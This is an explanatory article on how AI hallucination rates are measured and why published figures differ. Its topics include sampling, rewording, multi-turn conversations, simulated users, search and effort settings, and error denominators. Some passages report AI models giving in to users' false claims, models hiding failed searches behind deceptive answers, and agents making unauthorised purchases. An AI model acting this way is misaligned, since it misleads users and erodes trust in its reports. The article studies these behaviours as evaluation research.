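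But the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two teams also disagreed on questions from HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues found the general-purpose models ahead on it. Feng and colleagues used 187 of its questions and found OpenEvidence ahead on accuracy by 14.1 points, a smaller lead than on questions from OpenEvidence's own users. The first team had a panel of models grade the HealthBench answers against a rubric, while the second asked specialists which of two answers they preferred. The teams also tested different model versions, and answer length may have played a part. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83 percent of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for the second study, although the researchers who designed and analysed it have no affiliation with the company.

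The second set contains real questions, but not in the proportions in which users ask them. Feng and colleagues initially drew 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with details of a patient and half without. This is a sensible way to cover medicine broadly, but estimating how often OpenEvidence misinforms its users would require weighting each specialty by its share of the product's use and counting false answers rather than preferences.

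### Whose use is missing from the records

Every sample of real use is drawn from stored conversations, and some people are missing from these for reasons that may well be related to error rates. The most obvious gap is language, since AuthenHallu contains only English and Feng and colleagues excluded questions in other languages. Both medical samples come from the United States, one of them from a single hospital system, so neither reflects what doctors ask in countries with different drugs, guidelines and diseases.

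Consent rules also exclude some users from samples of real use. When OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model will behave, it uses only conversations from users who let the company improve its models with their data, and it leaves out those that involve images or other media. Users who refuse may be more cautious than average, or may ask about more sensitive matters. If they accounted for a quarter of all traffic and received false answers 8 percent of the time, while everyone else received them 4 percent of the time, the sample would show a rate of 4 percent when the true rate was 5. Nobody could check for this difference from the sample, because the company is not allowed to read the conversations of users who refuse.

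Efforts to protect privacy can remove the requests that matter most to the people who make them, because someone who includes many personal details probably means to act on the answer. Ren and colleagues dropped every dialogue with a redacted name. Feng and colleagues dropped medical questions that might identify a patient and had a model lightly rewrite the rest to remove identifying details. Their set also leaves out follow-up questions, although people often discover a misunderstanding only after the first reply.

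The way people use assistants also changes over time. Feng and colleagues drew their sample from more than seven million queries, but all of them date from 7 to 14 June, so they will include few questions about winter flu. Zhao recommends that testers put a date on an operational profile, list the groups and requests it fails to cover, and collect extra examples of rare requests with serious consequences, recording how they sampled them. Testers can also check whether a profile is adequate by comparing error rates weighted by it with the rates of failure in later use, which should match.

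## How questions are worded and how conversations unfold

Even with the right mix of subjects, test questions can misrepresent ordinary use if the testers tidy up the wording. The closed-book test scored 1 for delivery on PRECIS-2 because it used fixed wording and a single turn. A typical benchmark question might be "In what year was the author of the Italian novel *The Leopard* born?" The author, Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa, was born in 1896. A user might word the question differently, forget to mention that the novel is Italian, assume something false about the author, spread the details over several messages, or dispute the answer. Researchers have tested all of these changes, and most make models less accurate.

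### The same question in other words

The smallest change is a paraphrase, such as "What is the birth year of the person who wrote the Italian novel *The Leopard*?" For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard benchmarks. They left the four answer options and their order unchanged, then gave the questions to 34 models.

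Most models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 models scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher. Mean accuracy across the six benchmarks was about 59 percent on the original questions and 54 percent on the paraphrases. The paper gives no single figure for the drop, and the two averages cover slightly different sets of questions, so five points is only a rough estimate.

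The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. But on 15 to 30 percent of questions, the average model chose at least two different options across the six versions, so whether a user got the right answer could depend on how they phrased the question.

These results probably don't carry over directly to current assistants. Most of the 34 models were small, all are now old, and several did no better than guessing. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, which suggests that newer models would lose less accuracy. But the paraphrases were complete, grammatical sentences, whereas a real user might type "leopard author born when". Lunardi and colleagues also suspect that models had memorised some of the original questions, but their evidence,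 that more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, was not statistically significant.

### Missing facts and details that come later

If the user leaves out the word "Italian", the question has two reasonable answers, because the Norwegian crime writer Jo Nesbø, born in 1960, also wrote a novel published in English as *The Leopard*. A careful assistant would ask which book the user means or answer for both. If it replies only "1960", a user who meant Lampedusa may not notice the mistake.

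People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 benchmark tasks into fragments. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then adds the details one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours, when the correct answer is five.

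Laban and colleagues had fifteen models do each task in three ways: from the original text, from a single message listing all the fragments, and from a conversation that revealed one fragment per message. With the list, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so rewording alone did little harm. In conversation, performance fell by an average of 39 percent. Each model attempted each task ten times, and its best attempts got only 16 percent worse, while the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the task over just two messages was enough to cause the problem. The researchers found that models tend to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their own wrong attempts.

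Newer models still have this problem, but less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models released since GPT-5, and the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell in conversation by 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Luna's drop was the smallest, though Grok scored highest when it received everything at once. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026.

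Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's own earlier replies contributed to its failures. They replayed the conversations with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose by only 0.027. On tasks marked right or wrong, the change corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers but made 15 percent of the right answers wrong. Training seems to help more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a method that teaches models to wait for missing details raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on such conversations from 44.7 to 71.7 percent.

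Laban's tasks involve programming, arithmetic and summaries, none of which is a plain factual question. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the method to 750 questions that require combining several facts, like the one about *The Leopard*. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Without documents to search, the models' average score fell from 23 to 19 out of 100. With documents, scores were much higher but still fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7 percent. A large loss is not inevitable, since Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average.

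In these experiments, turning the question into a list of conversational clues lowered scores by about 5.8 points, averaged over the seven search methods. Spreading the clues over several messages then raised scores by about 0.6 points, partly because the system could search again after each message. Laban found the reverse, that spreading a question over several messages lowered scores more than rewording it did. A likely reason for the difference is that some search methods match the words of the question against the documents, so a vaguer wording finds worse documents.

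The scoring in both studies is generous as a measure of truthfulness. In Laban's tests, a conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer, and Handa and Azad count the best answer in each conversation. An assistant that first said 1960 and then, after learning that the novel is Italian, said 1896 would get full marks. The scores show how often a patient user eventually gets the right answer. To measure how often users receive false statements, a tester would also have to count the wrong answers along the way.

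*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions that real patients wrote. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than ones assembled from fragments, but the drop in scores is harder to interpret. The follow-up questions may be more difficult, and the comparison does not include the same questions asked on their own.

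### Questions built on a false premise

Users also include mistakes in their questions. Someone might ask how Lampedusa reacted to the reviews of *The Leopard*, although he died in 1957 and the novel came out in 1958. A model that can state both dates correctly may still describe his reaction.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) presents the same false claims to models in two ways. The user either asks the model to verify the claim or includes it in a request for information. Models object less often in the second case, even to claims they can identify as false when asked. When they do object, they often mix the correction with agreement, so the user may miss it. They also object less to claims the user attributes to a textbook than to claims the user attributes to a friend.

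Models differ in the size of the effect and in whether instructions help, and a benchmark of neutral questions would detect neither difference. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with questions derived from real search queries. It compares each model's answers with and without a false belief stated by the user. DeepSeek with reasoning off had the highest rate of wrong answers that matched the user's belief, 18.4 percent, while Doubao with reasoning on was right about as often with the false belief as without it. Instructing the models not to defer to the user raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points but did not help DeepSeek or Doubao.

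### Users who dispute a correct answer

An assistant that answers a question correctly may still adopt a false answer if the user argues for it. To measure how often this happens, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly in two different wordings. A scripted user then argued for a particular false answer in up to four messages, starting with a contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority. Eight small models that can run on a personal computer adopted the false answer in 52 to 96 percent of cases.

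When the user asked again, Qwen 3.5 4B returned to the right answer in 93 percent of the cases where it had given in, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in only 8 percent. Models that missed the right answer sometimes hedged or declined to answer instead of repeating the false one. In a separate set of 46 such cases, Llama gave the right answer 16 times with the argument still in the conversation and 42 times after the researchers replaced the argument with a neutral exchange, so it could still produce the fact but was less likely to do so after the argument.

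Larger models also give in, but which ones do depends on how the user disagrees. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each, a model had already answered, the user added one line of disagreement, and the model answered again. The researchers also ran every conversation without that line. This control matters because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 26 percent of the time.

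The table shows how much two kinds of disagreement increased the rate of changed answers, in percentage points above the control. The user either states the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questions the answer without offering another.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
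| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, rankings based on the two kinds of disagreement were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single score for resistance to pushback would therefore depend heavily on the tester's script. These figures come from 240 moral judgements, for which the researchers assumed no correct answer, so they measure changed answers, not errors. On arithmetic problems, which do have correct answers, Huang and Zhang found that one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Both behaviours count equally towards the rate of changed answers.

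A good test must also include users who are right. Dutta and colleagues tried a safeguard that asks the model the question again, without the earlier conversation, whenever it changes its answer. This reduced the false answers that persisted from 2 in 200 to none. But on another 200 questions, where the user's correction was right, it reduced correct final answers from 163 to zero.

Grading also becomes harder once a user objects. In an example from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model correctly dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989. When the user doubts this, the model agrees with the user, apologises for the supposed error and repeats the same date. A grader who checks only the date would mark the reply correct, but the user may well be confused by it.

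### Simulated users

Testing long conversations with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second model play the user. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy, gives the simulated user a plan of what to argue at each turn, a personal profile and a texting style. The simulated user writes five messages and adapts them to the assistant's replies. The 500 scenarios include cases where the assistant should hold its position and others where new evidence should change its mind. The researchers built each scenario twice and, where they could, kept a version that another model had failed. The failure rates are therefore for difficult conversations, as SimpleQA's error rates are for difficult questions.

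Simulated users can bias a result in either direction. Laban and colleagues think their test underestimates the loss in real conversations, because their simulated user eventually supplies every necessary detail and never changes the subject. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that this simulated user is too passive, because it never corrects the model's wrong assumptions. A real person who saw the assistant discussing Nesbø might say at once that they meant the Italian book.

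*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with people. The study used 2,124 conversations from 146 participants and 1,856 from simulated users, all about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. The simulated users wrote about 178 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, while people wrote 37. Simulated users were polite in 99.8 percent of conversations, and people in 4.7 percent. Simulated users also praised the assistant's replies in nearly every conversation, whereas most people gave no feedback. A simulated user like this gives the assistant far more information than a person would and is unlikely to dispute an answer unless instructed to.

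Wang and colleagues also found more hallucinations in the conversations with people than in the simulated ones. They attribute this partly to what people asked for, such as specific weather forecasts and web links, which assistants often got wrong. But they summarize the finding by saying that people are more likely to detect hallucinations, which is a different explanation. The study's design cannot separate the two, because participants marked errors in their own conversations while outside annotators marked errors in the simulated ones.

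The assistants also differed. The simulated users talked only to OpenAI's GPT models, while the human participants were also assigned models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Replies to people were about 2.6 times as long (1,308 tokens against 496), and longer replies have more room for errors. The evidence that people asked harder questions is fairly weak. On a five-point specificity scale, people's questions averaged 3.7 and simulated users' questions 3.5, and for study plans the simulated users' questions were more specific.

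A better comparison would give real and simulated users the same assistant and have the same outside annotators check both sets of conversations. Any remaining difference would come from what the users wrote. Participants could also mark errors in their own conversations, and comparing their marks with the annotators' would show how many errors they notice. Until someone does this, testers should not assume that an error rate measured with simulated users also holds for people.

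### Fixed wording and samples of wordings

Testers have good reasons to keep the wording fixed. If two models receive different versions of a question, a difference in their scores may come from the wording. Fixed wording also lets testers isolate causes. Huang and Zhang could attribute a change of answer to the user's objection only because everything else in the conversation was identical. The results of Lunardi and colleagues also suggest that one wording is usually enough if the aim is just to rank models on multiple-choice questions.

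A test that uses only one wording can mislead if that wording is unusual. Dutta and colleagues compared their standard one-message contradiction with twelve alternatives that two of them had written independently. On average, the alternatives persuaded three models less often, by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points. A test using only the standard message would have greatly overestimated how easily these models are persuaded.

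A sensible compromise is to collect many wordings, test every model on the same ones, and report the spread of results along with the average. Lunardi and colleagues did this by drawing 1,000 samples, each with one randomly chosen wording per question, and plotting the resulting scores.

A model's total score can vary little across wordings even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model always answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets the other 200 right in half of their wordings. Its average score is 90 percent. If each question's wording is drawn independently, the standard deviation of the score is √(200 × 0.25)/1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points, although one answer in five depends on the wording. Testers should also report the share of questions on which the answer changes.

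When a whole test uses the same message, as with pushback, adding questions does not reduce the error due to that message's wording. In Dutta's experiment, the standard deviation between the twelve messages was 8 to 13 points, depending on the model. If it is 10, a result based on one randomly chosen message has a standard error of at least 10 points from the wording alone. Averaging over twelve messages reduces this to 10/√12, or about 2.9 points. That calculation assumes the messages are a random sample of what users write, so taking them from real conversations would be better than having researchers or a model invent them.

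Whole conversations are harder to sample this way, because what a user writes next depends on the assistant's reply. Replaying recorded messages, as Li and colleagues did, keeps the user's side identical, but the user cannot react to a new answer. A simulated user can react, but each model gets a different conversation. Testers can run each scenario several times with different simulated users and report how much the results vary, but they still need some conversations with people to check that the simulated ones are realistic.

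## Which product is tested: search, settings and versions

Two people can ask ChatGPT the same question on the same day and get answers from different models, only one of which searched the web. A score describes one configuration: the model version, the hidden instructions (the system prompt) that the company places before each conversation, the tools the model can use, how much it reasons before answering, the software around it, and the safeguards that can block or redirect a reply. Changing one of these can affect the error rate more than switching to a competitor's model.

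PRECIS-2 covers these choices under setting, organisation and flexibility of delivery. When a developer runs a model in a research environment at its highest reasoning setting, the test is something like a drug trial run only by specialists. Testing the product with its default settings for new users is closer to ordinary care. Flexibility of delivery matters because some products adjust their own settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned first, depending on the type of conversation, its complexity and whether the user had asked for careful thought. A tester who calls the slower model directly bypasses this choice, which the product makes for every message.

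Hidden instructions can narrow the gap between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplaces, run with and without the instructions on asking for confirmation that users get by default. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8 percent of cases without the instructions and 8.0 percent with them. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were 3.4 and 3.0 percent, so the instructions reduced its lead from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0. This test measured harmful actions rather than false statements, but the card's tests of whether models mislead users about their work also leave out an instruction that OpenAI puts in all its own products to prevent this. Those tests may therefore overstate how often the models mislead users of these products.

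Safeguards can change which model answers. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' tasks, it used Claude Opus 5 wherever Anthropic's systems refused a request. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 58.1 percent for Fable 5.1, but some of the answers came from Opus 5.

### How much web search helps

Of all these settings, web search probably matters most for factual errors. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had models write long answers to questions from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, with browsing on and off. LongFact asks about concepts and specific things such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. The o3 model then listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them online. Two charts in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination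 Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show the share of claims that were wrong.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much harder comparison. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, told the models to cite sources, and had another model ask two follow-up questions. Outside programming, an automated judge opened the cited sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. A true statement with a bad citation therefore also counted as a hallucination.

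| Test | Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, specific things | o3 | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| LongFact, specific things | GPT-5, reasoning model | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| FActScore, biographies | GPT-5, reasoning model | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| HalluHard, average | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| HalluHard, average | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

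The error rates are percentages of claims, except that HalluHard's average includes programming, where the rate is the percentage of whole replies. Search reduced errors in every row, but by very different amounts. It removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies, which are easy to look up, and fewer than a third of GPT-5.2's errors on HalluHard. Within HalluHard, error rates rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 on legal questions (from 33.5 to 35.6 percent) and for Opus 4.5 on programming (from 25.7 to 29.0 percent), but increases this small could be due to chance.

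Web search makes the most difference on short, obscure questions. GPT-5's reasoning model answered 55 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web, according to its system card. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1 percent for the same model with search. The difference is smaller for typical replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models gave incorrect information in up to 5.8 percent of responses with browsing and 10.9 percent without, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

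Search also narrows the differences in accuracy between models. In August 2026, Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* reported that search raised the accuracy of four current models by between 34 and 76 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 47.9 points to 5.6. Vendors of search and testing software have an interest in such results, but Google's FACTS benchmark also shows a smaller gap with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists closed-book scores from 30.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. On a separate set of questions with search allowed, the same two models scored 73.2 and 83.8 percent.

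OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many requests from other companies' software do not use it, so the browsing-off score is more useful for those products.

### Errors that search introduces

A model that searches can find a bad source and repeat it. *WebGPT* (2021), an early OpenAI experiment with browsing, reports that a browsing model built on GPT-3 made fewer false statements than GPT-3 itself. But GPT-3, with a suitable prompt, had answered "I have no comment" to 49 percent of the questions in one test. The browsing model almost always tried to answer and sometimes quoted unreliable sites, so it answered some questions that GPT-3 had declined and got some of them wrong.

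Other errors come from misreading good sources. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5 percent of its claims, and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to papers in PDF format, which the models could find but not open. These errors may be harder for users to catch than invented references, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) found similar faults in assistants that carry out long searches. The best system gave an invalid citation or an unsupported answer in 23 percent of tasks, and the others did so in at least half.

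Search quality also varies with the question. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* tested six models with search on questions about BBC news stories. Four scored above 90 percent on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points when the models had to write their own answers. All six did worst in Hindi, often citing English-language pages. Models often made errors because they retrieved the wrong documents.

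Sometimes the search tool fails and the model's answer does not disclose it. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, o3 gave deceptive answers 61 percent of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 11 percent. A test that runs only while every tool works will miss these deceptive answers.

OpenAI's browsing comparison may also miss some errors from bad sources. The grader checked claims against the same web the model had searched, so a false claim would pass if both relied on the same mistaken page.

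### Reasoning effort and surrounding software

Many models let the user or developer choose how much they reason before answering, but more reasoning does not always reduce errors. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 percent at low effort, 33.5 percent at medium and 25.7 percent at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at all three levels tested. Fan and colleagues observe that models that reason more tend to write longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong.

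The software around a model, often called a harness, controls what the model remembers and which tools it has. The clearest measurements of its effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. These measurements show how much a score can depend on the harness, although the benchmark does not test truthfulness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, as it does in ChatGPT, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

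ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the benchmark's makers, reports results for the newer model under both arrangements. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Raising the effort setting from low to maximum took the score from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness, but only from 98.0 to 98.6 percent with the other. A tester who varied only the effort would have concluded that it mattered a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the harness.

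ARC Prize defends both tests. The standard harness compares models fairly because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The other test shows how a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. This is close to the distinction Schwartz and Lellouch drew. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the settings of its products, which would make tests more pragmatic. OpenAI's models also score higher on such tests, although other companies' models can benefit too. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16 to 99.95 percent with Strands Agents' own harness.

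Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026, and some of the scores in the announcement changed within hours. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune. The page listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent at 2:23 p.m., 2 percent by 5:20 p.m., and 4.2 percent again by the following evening. The rate for Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back.

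OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available model performs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, said companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also criticized the system card because it included hardly any details of the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, but wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score.

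OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but variation of a few points is large relative to a rate of 4.2 percent. The revision more than halved Astra's rate and changed the ratio between the two models from 2.9 to 4.7. Whether this could be chance depends on the number of test items, which is not given. If the benchmark had 500 items and the two runs were independent, the difference of 2.2 points would have a standard error of about 1.1 points and could barely be chance. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.35 points, and something in the test or the model must have changed. Both models' rates moved in the same direction, which suggests a change in the settings or the grading, though two models are too few to be sure.

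The 4.2 percent may not even concern facts about the world. The announcement lists the "internal hallucination benchmark" in a table of alignment tests, and its text describes a "capability-hallucination" evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. That roughly matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. If this is the same test, the figure measures false claims about the model's own abilities and tools. TNW reports a hallucination rate of 51 percent for Astra on an outside firm's knowledge test, with different questions and a different way of counting.

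The section on hallucinations in Astra's system card covers a different test, which uses the same kind of user-flagged conversations that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol, and that the improvement is greatest at very low reasoning settings. The test does not measure how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use, because it consists of error-prone cases, and the announcement does not give that rate either.

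### The case for testing at maximum effort

According to a note in the announcement, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", and the tests ran in a research environment or through the API, whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and tools are different. These tests would score low on PRECIS-2 for setting and organisation.

Taking the best of several results also inflates the score slightly. If a model is equally accurate at six effort levels, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest of the six will be about 1.3 points too high on average. A draft of the announcement gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the score ARC Prize measured at maximum effort with OpenAI's memory features. The published 99.9 percent matches the score at the "high" setting, the best of the six.

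Testing at maximum effort is still useful for learning what a model can do, because a low limit on time or reasoning can understate its ability. OpenAI removed a six-hour limit from one cybersecurity test because an attacker might not stop after six hours. In tests of truthfulness, maximum effort helps separate what a model cannot get right from what it gets wrong because its time or reasoning was limited. If it still invents citations with search on and plenty of time, a change of settings is unlikely to help, and the developers need to change the model. Comparing companies' default settings is also a problem, because the defaults partly reflect how much computing each company is willing to pay for.

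A best-effort score can't replace a score at the default setting. Astra's largest gains on flagged conversations came at low effort, so a comparison at maximum effort alone would understate the improvement for people who use the fastest settings. Reporting every effort level, as ARC Prize did, covers both best-effort and default performance.

### Free and paid users

The default also varies between users. OpenAI announced Astra for ChatGPT's paid plans but not for free accounts, and left it switched off for large organisations until an administrator enabled it. When GPT-5 came out, a smaller "mini" version took over once a user reached a usage limit. On SimpleQA without the web, the mini reasoning model answered 22 percent of questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly, while the full reasoning model answered 55 percent correctly and 40 percent wrongly. A user who reached the limit would therefore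 have had a model that gave far fewer correct answers but declined to answer more often.

GPT-5's fast and reasoning models also differed on prompts typical of ChatGPT, with browsing on. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* quotes the share of responses with at least one major factual error as 11.6 percent for the fast model and 4.8 percent for the reasoning model. In an invented example, one in twenty of a free user's messages goes to the reasoning model, and half of a subscriber's do. If their questions are equally difficult, the free user gets a major error in about 11.3 percent of responses and the subscriber in 8.2 percent, so a single score for "GPT-5" would not describe both.

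An update can also affect free and paying users differently. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was lower with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

### How long a result stays valid

A product can change while its name stays the same. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o and rewrote the system prompt of the version that remained. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives separate SimpleQA results for two versions of GPT-5, dated 15 August and 3 October. A name may also refer to more than one model on the same day, since OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one it tested.

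Replacing the default model can greatly change how often an assistant hallucinates. According to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*, that model produced 26.8 percent fewer hallucinations than its predecessor with web search and 19.7 percent fewer without, on OpenAI's questions about subjects such as medicine and law. OpenAI reports in *GPT-5.3 Instant* that the model became better at combining what it finds online with what it already knows. GPT-5.5 Instant then replaced it as ChatGPT's default and made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims on OpenAI's high-stakes questions, according to Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. Even an accurate measurement of the older default would therefore have overstated the new one's error rate on such questions by a factor of about two.

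Published results can also be wrong from the start. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores in the system card because it had misconfigured the test.

A test result stops being valid when the product's configuration changes enough to matter. Outsiders often don't know when that happens, so no fixed period of validity makes sense. Testers can at least record the date, the version if the company discloses it, the subscription tier, the effort setting and whether search was on, and repeat the test at intervals. They would need about 550 independently sampled questions each time to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 4 to 8 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 4 to 5 percent would take about 6,700.

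## What counts as an error, and out of how many answers

Two testers can ask the same product the same questions, agree on which answers are wrong, and still publish hallucination rates that differ by a factor of two, because they divide the errors by different totals. In PRECIS-2, the choice of total falls under primary analysis, and the choice of what to mark as wrong falls under primary outcome.

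### One set of answers, three error rates

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models. The models are now old, but they are a good example because they differ so much in how often they guess. SimpleQA's grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
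| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Incorrect (errors per question) | 26% | 75% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

OpenAI could truthfully have reported the hallucination rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini as 26, 54 or 33 percent, depending on which questions it counted. The model gave a wrong answer to 26 percent of all questions, which shows how often someone who asks such a question gets a false answer. It was wrong on 54 percent of the questions it attempted, which shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. Counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly shows what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. On those, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer 33 percent of the time, and o4-mini almost always did.

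The comparison between the models also depends on the denominator. o4-mini makes about three times as many errors per question as the other model, but only 1.4 times as many per attempted answer. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, by 24 percent to 22, although it gave 49 more false answers per hundred questions. OpenAI gave a figure of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and briefly changed it to 2, but it is hard to compare with any other rate without knowing what OpenAI divided by.

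### Wrong guesses on AA-Omniscience

Many of the hallucination rates quoted for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The last row of the table above uses this definition. The current version of the test has 3,000 unpublished questions and allows no tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

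The latest figures come from two Artificial Analysis announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
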